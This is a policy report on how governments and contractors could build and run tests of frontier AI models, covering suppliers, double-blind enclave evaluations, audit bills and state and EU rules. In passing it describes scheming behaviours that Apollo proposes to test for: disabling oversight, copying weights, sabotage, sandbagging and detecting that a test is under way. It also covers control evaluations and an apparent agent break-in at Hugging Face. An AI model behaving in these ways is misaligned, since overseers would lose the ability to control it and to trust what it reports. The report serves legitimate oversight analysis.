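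Scale published DualChem's overall results but held back the test data, which Max Fenkell, its head of policy, told FedScoop was essential for trusting the scores. By contrast, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, uses WMDP-Chem, a public set of 408 multiple-choice questions. The report acknowledges that this benchmark does not assess whether a model would give dangerous help in a conversation. Anyone can look for mistakes in WMDP-Chem, but a model may have memorised it. Keeping DualChem's questions private avoids that problem but prevents outside checking. Scale also sells training data to developers, so it would need to keep the staff who do that work well apart from those who guard the questions, which could easily leak by accident.

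Fenkell said that Scale could "easily" build more such tests in any field the government cares about. The first took 20 months from agreement to publication, four times as long as UK AISI and SpecterOps spent building Zero Energy. Later tests may go faster because the partners have already settled how to work together. Chemists with security clearance could extend DualChem with secret questions, though neither Scale nor the centre has announced such a version.

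### Choosing a supplier

Four kinds of organisation could plausibly build these tests. The table gives rough judgements, and individual organisations differ a great deal.

| Supplier | AI skill | Clearances | Independence from developers | Freedom to publish | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing FFRDCs | Good in cyber security, less proven on frontier models | Many | High | Limited by the sponsoring agency | Fairly fast under current contracts |
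| Commercial firms | High at the best firms | Varies | Low if developers are also clients | Depends on the contract | From months to nearly two years |
| Research groups such as METR and Apollo | Very high, especially on agents and deception | Probably few | Mixed | High for open work | Fast, but few staff |
| National laboratories | High in weapons science, mixed in model testing | Many | Fairly high | Limited by security review | Probably slow |

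LawAI thought federally funded research and development centres (FFRDCs) were the easiest to call on in a crisis. Their long-term contracts with a sponsoring agency limit their outside work. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Iris Liu proposes that the Defense Department bring these centres into the classified testing under Executive Order 14409. She objects that the NSA's director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch errors. She suggests using centres run by MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Carnegie Mellon University as outside assessors. Cleared agencies would keep the final decision, as they do when the government approves cloud services.

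Liu argues that federally funded research and development centres (FFRDCs) have no stake in the outcome because developers don't fund them. They also have secure facilities, technical staff and experience of working with the agencies that run the benchmark. She accepts that an extra assessor takes time and money, but thinks the existing contracts keep the cost manageable. Her case for their independence from developers is convincing. But they are less independent of the government, because the NSA belongs to the department that would appoint them. An FFRDC would probably find and report a broken checker, but it might be slower to tell its sponsor that the whole threshold made no sense.

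Existing FFRDCs may also lack the necessary AI expertise. Another Federation of American Scientists proposal, *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, argues that they do not meet the Commerce Department's needs. It says Carnegie Mellon's centre has deep expertise in building AI systems, but focuses its AI work on defence rather than the full evaluation of frontier models. Anyone who wants a new FFRDC has to show that existing ones can't do the job, so the Federation has a reason to stress the gap. LawAI had similar doubts about the existing centres' AI expertise.

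The proposed laboratory would be a new federally funded research and development centre for the Commerce Department, and could avoid the federal pay limits that put off AI researchers. It would also let staff publish, a freedom some industry researchers value enough to move to universities for much lower pay. A prototype with dozens of researchers would cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The proposal compares a full version to Carnegie Mellon's centre, which has about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million a year. Much of the work would need no security clearances, but some staff would need them for tasks such as checking whether a model could leak particular secret data.

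Recent FFRDCs have taken about 18 months to set up, so a laboratory announced today would open in mid-2028. It would be a reasonable long-term investment, but it could not help with the models developers are about to release. Secret work would also reduce the staff's freedom to publish, which was supposed to attract them.

Commercial firms can start sooner, and some, such as SpecterOps and Irregular, are very skilled. Scale has worked on biology as well as chemistry. In a study by Scale AI, the nonprofit SecureBio and researchers at Oxford and Berkeley, people without expertise who used AI beat trained experts on several biosecurity benchmarks. But Scale's proposal would make outside evaluators "the backbone" of government testing, and Scale sells outside evaluation. It has also worked for leading developers since 2023, and in June 2025 Meta, which trains frontier models itself, took a 49%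 stake in the company. These interests are a good reason not to give Scale the only copy of DualChem, though they don't mean it is a bad test.

METR and Apollo Research probably understand the behaviour of AI agents better than most contractors do, though their ties to developers complicate the case for commissioning them. Apollo has also proposed what defence and intelligence agencies should test. Its *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025) is about the danger that a model working for the government might scheme, hiding its abilities or aims while pursuing its own goals. Such a model could, for example, misrepresent facts to intelligence analysts.

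Apollo recommends tests for eight kinds of behaviour, including disabling oversight, copying the model's weights elsewhere, sabotaging a task and deliberately underperforming. It also recommends control evaluations, which check whether the safeguards around a model would contain it if the other tests had missed its scheming. Testers would begin with unclassified information and low stakes, then move gradually to more sensitive settings. If the model behaved badly there, they would return it to a controlled environment for closer study.

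Agencies would write down the results they expect before testing begins. Apollo suggests that, until new guidance is ready, the Defense and Homeland Security departments put acceptable failure rates into "Other Transaction" agreements, which are flexible contracts outside most federal purchasing rules. Low rates take many runs to confirm. Testers would need about 3,000 runs without a single case of sabotage to be 95% confident that a model sabotages fewer than one task in 1,000. Even that would prove little if the model detected that it was being tested, as Astra often did when Apollo examined it. Apollo builds tests like these and would be a natural supplier, so it could benefit if agencies follow its advice. But starting with unclassified tests is sensible whoever builds them, and it lets people without clearances do much of the early work.

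Many of the Energy Department's national laboratories, which employ cleared weapons experts, are also FFRDCs. The Federation of American Scientists notes that Los Alamos and Lawrence Berkeley have large AI programmes, but these aim mainly to speed up scientific discovery. The laboratories would be the natural choice to write secret chemistry or nuclear questions, but a less obvious one to build the software for testing an agent.

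No single supplier has all five strengths, so the agency should probably split the contract. For the hospital test, a research group or a specialist firm could build the software and the open tasks. An FFRDC could then install the software in a secure facility, help cleared staff add the secret tasks and maintain the test. This adds a handover, which can go wrong like the others, but the government wouldn't need to find one organisation equally good at AI and secrecy.

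### Testing when neither side may see the other's secrets

A finished test is of little use if the agency won't send its tasks to the developer and the developer won't send its model to the agency. In March 2026 CAISI agreed to study ways around this problem with OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes software that lets organisations compute things together without sharing their data. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) lists national security among the possible reasons for keeping a model or benchmark confidential.

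Google DeepMind tried OpenMined's software on one of its own models that August. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced the trial, and *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how it worked. The test ran in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer where the processor encrypts everything in memory. The company that owns the computer cannot read this data because the keys stay inside the chip and disappear when the enclave shuts down.

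Each side also needs to know which program will handle its data. When the enclave starts, it computes a hash of its software, a short code that changes if anyone alters it. The chip signs the hash with a key derived from secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into the chip. Each side can then compare the hash with that of the program it agreed to and send its data only if they match.

Trask and colleagues illustrate the idea with two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their wealth. The millionaires read a short program that compares two numbers, outputs who has more and deletes everything. They check that the enclave is running this program and then send in their bank balances.

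An AI test is harder because the programs contain secrets too. The developer may want to hide how its model runs, and the evaluator may want to hide how it scores the answers. In Trask and colleagues' design, each side can hide parts of its code. The software guarantees that the hidden parts use only approved operations, such as addition, and none that could send data out of the enclave. Each side reviews the visible parts of the other's code, and the test starts only when both approve. The side that launched the enclave can switch it off but has no other special power.

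In the trial, the evaluators tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small commercial model. AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, used prompts from AILuminate, a benchmark that belongs to the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts were about weapons, cyber attacks and other dangers, and no model had ever processed them. Singapore's AI safety institute used its own prompts. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the answers. Anthropic and UK AISI had tried PySyft in 2024, but only with GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public biology dataset.

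The protection was weaker than "double-blind" suggests. AVERI accepted that it could not inspect all of the program that ran Gemini, because rewriting the program entirely in open code would have taken too much engineering. Outsiders also could not rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly to confirm its hash, and Google's own services signed and verified the report on what was running. The method assumes that the computer's owner will not conspire with the chip's maker. Google owned both the computer and the model, so AVERI was relying partly on the company it wanted to keep its prompts from. Trask and colleagues, many of whom work at Google, disclose these limits. The prompts were still much safer than if AVERI had sent them through an ordinary API.

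For a classified test, the agency could put the enclave in its own secure facility. The secret tasks would then stay on government computers, and the developer's weights would stay encrypted there. The developer would have much less reason to refuse to send a copy. But it would have to believe that the NSA, which would have physical access to the chips and employs some of the world's best codebreakers, could not extract the keys.

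Encryption slows computation by less than 5%, and Trask and colleagues found that the main bottleneck was legal agreements and code review. The trial used a single graphics chip, whereas the largest models need many chips working together. A cyber range would add dozens of simulated computers and far more code to review. Enclaves will probably be practical for secret questions about chemistry or biology well before they can hold something like Zero Energy.

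A simpler solution is a middleman that data owners and developers both trust. NIST (2026) took on this role in July when it launched its AI Technology Evaluation. Data owners give NIST a dataset and a task, developers submit a model, and NIST runs the test and publishes the score with a measure of its uncertainty. The evaluation started with three tasks and results from one model, and NIST plans to expand it to hundreds of tasks.

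In its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) FAQs*, NIST promises to protect the data and models as "controlled unclassified information", a category for sensitive material that is not classified. The programme therefore could not hold the 20 secret flaws in the hospital example. It might suit the 70 private open tasks, because developers could get a score from NIST without seeing the tasks or dealing with the NSA. NIST also warns that scores on its few current tasks should not be expected to carry over to new ones.

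### Dependence, capture and lost findings

An agency that buys a test can come to depend on the seller. The test software needs updating as models and their tools change, and if only the contractor understands it, the contractor can raise its price or let the quality slip. The contract should therefore give the government the source code, all the open tasks and the right to hire someone else to maintain them. These rights help little unless the agency's own staff can run the software. The agency could also pay a second firm for every faulty task it finds in the first firm's work.

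FFRDCs have this problem too. The Federation of American Scientists notes earlier concerns that agencies renewed these centres' contracts without properly considering alternatives, and that some centres took on work beyond their original purpose. When the Energy Department increased its oversight, people complained of micromanagement. A panel of experts found that the best sponsors set the goals and let the laboratory choose the methods. That is good advice for research, but an agency commissioning a classified test needs some say in the method, or it won't know what a score means.

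Capture is a subtler danger, in which the contractor's interests shape the findings. A firm that works for developers may avoid tests that would embarrass its clients, while one that sells tests to the government gains from making the threat look large. In May 2026 Scale wrote that Washington had no standing, independent ability to evaluate models. Two weeks earlier, its own partner CAISI had announced more than 40 completed evaluations, so the government did have an evaluator, though one too small for the job. Agencies can reduce the pressure on a contractor by paying for sound tasks regardless of how models score on them. They could also ban the contractor from working for the developers it helps to test, though this would rule out many of the most capable firms.

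Commissioned tests could also deprive the public of findings. If METR moved ten researchers from public reports to classified tests, outsiders would lose those reports and might get nothing in return. Merve Hickok points out in Tech Policy Press that Executive Order 14409 requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives the Government Accountability Office no role. Civilian testing does not guarantee openness either. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency.

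A contractor with the right to publish may be more open than the agency it works with. Scale released DualChem's chemistry scores for about 30 models while the administration was still keeping the centre from publishing its own assessments. The open part of a commissioned test could make cyber scores public in the same way, provided that the agency cannot withdraw the right to publish after seeing them.

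Nonprofits may not want the work, because many exist to inform the public and their foreign staff could not normally get American clearances. But METR has already accepted some secrecy by letting OpenAI redact its report on the Hugging Face agents, and Apollo has offered the Defense Department detailed advice. Both could build open tasks without entering a secure facility. A deeper reason for reluctance is that the NSA itself hacks foreign networks, so tools that bring out a model's full hacking ability in a test would also help the agency use that model in real attacks. A contract could restrict the tools to testing, but a nonprofit without clearances could not check whether the NSA complied.

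## Laws and proposals for dividing the work

A contract to build a test binds only the agency and the organisation that builds it. It doesn't oblige a developer to hand over a model or act on a bad score. In 2026 US policymakers were trying or debating four arrangements that might impose such obligations.

| Arrangement | Who builds and runs the tests | Who pays | Who sees the results | Who can act on them |
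|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies police themselves with outside auditors | The company and an auditor it chooses | The company | Managers and a board committee | The company |
| Government licenses private verifiers | A verifier whose methods the government has approved | The developer | The developer and the Commerce Department in full, the public in part | The developer, or the commerce secretary in an emergency |
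| A strong civilian agency tests for itself | The agency, with contractors | Taxpayers | The agency and the developer, and the public if the agency may publish | The developer, unless Congress gives the agency more power |
| Security agencies test in secret | Cleared government staff | Taxpayers | A few officials, and the developer if they choose to tell it | Officials, through informal pressure or other laws |

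### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord on AI safety with President Trump. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text. Each company commits to four layers of checks:

- Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking into systems.
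- An internal team makes sure that the controls work.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether they work as intended.
- An independent committee of the board receives everyone's reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

The accord is not enforceable. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that it has no penalties and no supervising agency. It also sets no qualifications for auditors and does not require them to publish their findings. Trump called it "morally binding". A company that lied to investors about passing an audit might break securities law, with or without the accord. Some large companies stayed out. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

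The auditor's task is also narrow, and a control that works as intended may still be the wrong one. OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents did not cover the ExploitGym tests in July, so an auditor who checked only whether the monitor worked might have passed it.

CNA (2026), citing a White House statement, reports that officials met the six companies (xAI by then under the name SpaceX) on 3 December and set dates. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls, and its board committee "will aim" to have met to review compliance.

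That gave the companies four weeks to hire an auditor, in a field with few qualified organisations. METR accepts no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, so a company could not hire it in the usual sense. The deadline therefore favours commercial firms, especially those that already work for the company. The auditors will also start a month before the standards they are supposed to check must be in place. The dates are still useful, because from January anyone can ask the six companies who their auditors are.

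According to the accord, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. Nat Purser of AVERI, the AI auditing institute that took part in Google DeepMind's double-blind trial, wants to codify them now. Her organisation wants compulsory audits for all frontier developers, and she told AP that oversight gets harder as models get more powerful (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026).

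Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed a more organised kind of self-policing, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that oversees American stockbrokers. AI companies would fund a standards body, which would test the models they volunteered up to 30 days before release. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, objects that this puts the measuring inside the institutions being measured. The comparison with FINRA also makes the proposal look stronger than it is, because brokers generally have to join FINRA, which can fine or expel them and answers to a federal regulator.

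### Licensing private verifiers

On 4 June 2026, Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, and her Republican colleague Jay Obernolte released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would make outside checks compulsory without having the government do them all. CAISI would license private bodies, called independent verification organisations, to audit developers. Every frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue would have to hire one, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. CAISI would get $100 million a year for three years and could pay experts more than the normal federal scale.

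The government would accredit the verifiers who check the models and discipline those who do it badly. The nonprofit Fathom, which developed and promotes this approach, argues that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law. In Fathom (2026), its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, calls for a competitive market of verifiers who can improve their methods without waiting for Congress. The shortage of government staff is another good reason for the approach, since even CAISI's small team could probably judge the methods of five or six verifiers.

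Trahan and Obernolte developed the scheme further in the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced on 23 July. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would issue the licences instead of CAISI. The text, in the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), separates two kinds of check:

- A "large" developer has over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. It must hire an auditor every year to check whether it follows its own safety framework.
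- A "very large" developer has over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. It must also keep a licensed verifier, who judges whether the framework is good enough.

The second check matters more. A company that promised to run a useless test, and ran it, would pass the annual audit.

Suppose a verifier finds that a model can break into hospital records and that the developer's filters miss a fifth of attempts. The verifier sends its report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't edit it first, as OpenAI could with METR's reports. The developer has 14 days to describe its fix, and the verifier then has seven days to say whether it thinks the fix is adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must send the department its own response and publish a redacted version. The verifier repeats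 the assessment at least every six months. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must alert the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

The verifier could demand unredacted records and access to staff and systems, and a developer that refused could be fined up to $1 million a day. Evaluators would then largely no longer need a company's goodwill to get access. They would still need it to get hired, because the developer chooses its verifier and presumably pays the fee. Credit-rating agencies had the same incentive before 2008, when they gave top ratings to bad mortgage bonds whose issuers were paying them. The bill offers some protection by requiring licence applicants to show that they are independent of the AI industry and by letting Commerce order a new assessment to see whether it reproduces the first one's findings.

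Commerce can also revoke the licence of a verifier that approves an unsafe model. But this threat is weak if failures are rare. If a badly checked model had a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year, its verifier would have about a 95% chance of getting through five years without one. The bill also protects licensed verifiers from lawsuits over disasters, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. Small organisations might not take the work without this protection, but it leaves the repeat assessments as the main way to catch a careless verifier.

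The bill's weakest part is the standard verifiers would apply. A developer's precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a model would bring $5 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing a $100 billion disaster. The expected loss is $1 billion, so on a simple reading the model passes. At a 10% chance, the expected loss is $10 billion and it fails. No existing evaluation can reliably distinguish a 1% chance from a 10% one. The people who bear the loss may also not be those who benefit.

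A developer could also reject the verifier's advice. The fines cover failing to hire a verifier, withholding access and skipping reports. Commerce could, however, write rules on when developers must make corrections. Fathom supports the bill but wants the government to have more ways to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

The secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use once a threat is imminent. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a provisional order could last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and each would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. The developer could demand a quick hearing and go to court. Anthropic had none of these protections when the government shut off Fable 5 in June. However, that shutdown lasted less than three weeks, so a similar one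 could begin and end under a provisional order, before the secretary had to make a full written finding.

This would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. They could still restrict it on other grounds, such as the risk of a foreign military obtaining it. The bill also gives the secretary an incentive not to publish testing methods, because the secretary must apply any relevant published methods before making a finding but can skip that step if the department has published none. Congress could fix this by requiring the department to publish its methods.

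The bill would apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the under secretary could raise that threshold but not lower it. If developers learned to train dangerous models with less computing power, the law would not cover those models, however rich the company was. The bill would also take effect slowly. Commerce would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would have up to a year to comply after it licensed the first verifier able to take a client. A law signed in January 2027 might therefore not produce a compulsory assessment until mid-2028. IFP notes that leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic expect AI research to be fully automated by 2028.

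### Where the verification bills stand

Most of the Great American AI Act was split into 11 bills, rather than kept as one, to avoid sending it through as many as eight committees, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The FRONTIER Act went separately to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote in December on a package combining the pieces. The package had not become law by early December, and any bill that Congress hasn't passed when its term ends in January has to start again.

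Democrats will have majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate in the next Congress, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Trahan will be in the majority, but Trump can veto a bill he thinks would slow the industry. If every Democrat voted to override a veto, about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators would have to join them. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), sees support in both parties for compulsory safety frameworks but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

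### A stronger civilian agency

The AI Security and Innovation Act would establish CAISI in law, so that an administration could not abolish it on its own. The House Science Committee approved the bill 29–0 on 25 June, and AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) lists no later step.

The vote was unanimous, but a House rule limited how much money the bill could authorise. Bills like this one cannot exceed a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, which was $20 million for CAISI, Transformer reports. The rule blocked amendments that members had prepared for a larger sum, closer to the $100 million in the Great American AI Act. Even the Science Committee's Republican chairman, Brian Babin, thought the funding should perhaps be higher than the amendments proposed, according to *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*.

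Authorising money only permits Congress to spend it, and Congress would still have to appropriate it separately. At the cost per employee in IFP's plan, $20 million would pay for about 44 people, not the 184 IFP recommends. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that the centre could then do what it already does, only "a little bit better, and a little bit more."

The centre would still have no power to demand a model. The bill calls for a study of whether the centre needs more authority and whether it should leave NIST. Some members have discussed moving it to the departments of Energy, War or State, because the Commerce Department's main job is to promote economic growth, which could conflict with reporting that a profitable product is dangerous. Energy has its own national security resources and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. But moving an organisation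 this small could easily delay its work by a year and cause some of its staff to leave. IFP would keep the centre at Commerce and thinks the centre's autonomy matters more than its size. It wants the centre to have direct access to a cabinet member or senior White House official.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group in Washington, proposes a bolder plan. Under its *Frontier AI Framework* (2026), the government would, from the start, test the models and inspect the safety practices of every developer the law covers. Licensed verifiers might later help, but only the government could impose binding consequences. The plan avoids having developers pay the people who judge them, but it would need far more staff than $20 million could pay for, so it makes little sense without a much larger budget.

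*Check Before Launch*, by the centrist think tank Third Way, proposes compulsory vetting before release through either CAISI or licensed verifiers. Agencies whose classified information might affect whether a model is safe to release would also have a role. Developers may object that this gives the government a veto, but Third Way replies that the government already has one.

### Public tools beside secret tests

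Of the four arrangements, only secret testing under Executive Order 14409 uses the NSA's knowledge directly. The treatment of GPT-5.6 suggested that it can also lead to quick action. But hospitals and power companies benefit only if someone turns the findings into advice. At a hearing two days after Trump signed the order, Representative Andy Ogles, who chairs the House subcommittee on cyber security, said he would watch how CISA did this. *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026) contains the transcript.

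Jake Taylor, who set up the American centre at NIST in 2023 and now runs the company Axiomatic AI, calls the classified benchmark a good first step. He wants the centre to also publish a second tier of evaluations, using standard tools that anyone can apply. This tier would start with subjects on which NIST's consortium already has working groups, such as biodefence and child safety. The published results would show what a system does reliably, where it fails and how much has not been measured.

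Taylor compares this with chip-making. A factory that measures a wafer after each step can find out which step went wrong and correct it, whereas a test at the end shows only that the wafer is faulty. Most frontier models are tested only at the end. Taylor thinks his team's mistake in 2023 was failing to place evaluators inside the companies, which it had neither the money nor the access to do.

His way of getting companies to take part needs no new regulator, because federal agencies buy a great deal of AI and could require each product to come with results from the public tests. NIST has used this method since 1995 for cryptographic products, which it validates before agencies buy them. This requirement would put less pressure on a developer that earns most of its money from other customers, and it would not affect models that a company uses only internally.

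One objection to publishing a test is that it shows an adversary what to evade. Taylor replies that cryptography settled this question long ago, since the algorithms protecting federal systems are public and people trust them for that reason. The comparison holds only in part, because a published algorithm stays secure if its users keep their keys secret, but a published test question loses its value once a model has trained on it. NIST could publish the software, the scoring rules and some sample tasks, and keep the remaining questions private. Outsiders could then check the method, which is most of what Taylor wants.

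### State and European rules

State laws require much less outside evaluation than the FRONTIER Act would. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a model, they must also disclose how much outside evaluators were involved, but a company could comply by explaining that it used them very little.

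New York's RAISE Act also requires developers to publish frameworks, and these cover models used internally too. But IFP finds that neither state's law would have required OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face incident. Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, and IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* finds that all three states combine transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. It describes the federal draft's twice-yearly audits by licensed verifiers as a dramatic expansion. The state laws cap fines at $1 million to $3 million, while a ten-day violation under the federal draft could cost $10 million.

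The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting for catastrophic AI risks. State attorneys general could still receive the federal reports and sue over violations. The Great American AI Act's broader limits on state law put off most Democrats, which Transformer reports all but ended its chances in the current Congress. The FRONTIER Act's narrower limits also raise a fair concern about timing, because if the state rules lapsed when the president signed the bill, more than a year could pass before a licensed verifier had to assess anyone.

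Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models, in addition to their own tests. A model is exempt from outside testing if it is demonstrably as safe as one already assessed, or if the company looked for a suitable evaluator and found none. The second exemption is easier to meet because there are so few evaluators.

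Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined when it came out. But the EU's AI Act binds companies that offer models in Europe, and following the code is one way to show compliance. The European Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and it can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. For a company with $100 billion in sales, that is $3 billion, a thousand times the highest cap in US state law. The EU has stronger legal powers than the US federal government, but most of the companies, and the people who know their models best, are in the United States.

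### Matching the arrangement to the danger

The best way to divide testing depends on who knows enough to write the test, who can get access to the model and who can act on a bad score. The answers are very different for nuclear weapons risks than for the risk of an AI agent escaping its sandbox.

Governments hold most of the relevant knowledge about nuclear weapons, and it is secret by law. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* accepts that no private company can replicate the government's classified intelligence, secure computing and expertise in defending against such weapons. Access is fairly easy to arrange, because weapons experts can learn a lot by questioning a model without having its weights. The government should therefore write and judge these tests. The developer is best placed to filter dangerous conversations, as Anthropic did with the nuclear agency's help, and a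 private verifier could still check that the filter is switched on and how often it raises false alarms. As a further defence, the state can control enriched uranium, which a model can't supply.

Knowledge about cyber attacks is much more widely spread. The NSA knows of secret flaws, but others have expertise too. OpenAI's own specialists got more alarming results from GPT-6 Astra than an outside firm did, and UK AISI built its hardest range with a private company. Testers need a lot of computing power and a version of the model without safeguards, and the developer usually supplies both. Software makers, anyone who runs a network and many others can act on the results, but only if they hear about them. A civilian agency that publishes is therefore best placed to lead cyber testing, with the NSA adding secret tasks and a confidential annex. The current American arrangement is nearly the reverse,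 since the NSA's director decides which models qualify and the civilian centre can't publish.

Biologists and chemists who can write good questions mostly work in universities, companies and nonprofits such as SecureBio, although governments know more about past weapons programmes. Classifying the whole test would exclude many of these scientists, especially foreign ones. A private test set would keep the questions from developers and poisoners, and either the civilian centre or a licensed verifier could run it. Specialists with security clearance could add a small classified section.

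The two dangers differ in how much time there is to respond. A virus can spread from person to person, unlike a poison, and IFP warns that defences against some AI-designed threats may not be ready in time. Controls on a poison's ingredients also give the police another chance to stop an attack. A new vaccine takes months to make and distribute, whereas a software maker can sometimes fix a flaw in days. The case for a legal duty to test before release is therefore strongest in biology, especially for open-weight models, which nobody can recall. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk includes help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, which the classified cyber threshold does not cover.

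Secret government testing is least suited to loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developer's wishes and the developer can't stop it. Developers and a few nonprofits such as METR, Apollo and Redwood Research know the most about this danger. The developer controls the evidence, which is in training records, internal use and the model's reasoning. Harm can also begin long before release, so a 30-day review of a finished model would come too late. Only the developer can switch a model off within minutes, but it loses money by doing so.

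Licensed verifiers are the best fit here, if they have a legal right to enter the company and the backing of a government agency. The FRONTIER Act covers internal use, and large developers would have to send the Commerce Department a summary of the risks from that use about every three months. The accord also covers models that hack into systems unintentionally, but a company can replace an auditor it dislikes.

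Developers would also have 72 hours to report a "loss of control", a term the bill's definitions do not explain. The Hugging Face break-in would probably count as one. The 72 hours would start when the company has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has happened. OpenAI did not connect its security alarm to the break-in until 20 July, after Hugging Face had contained and disclosed it.
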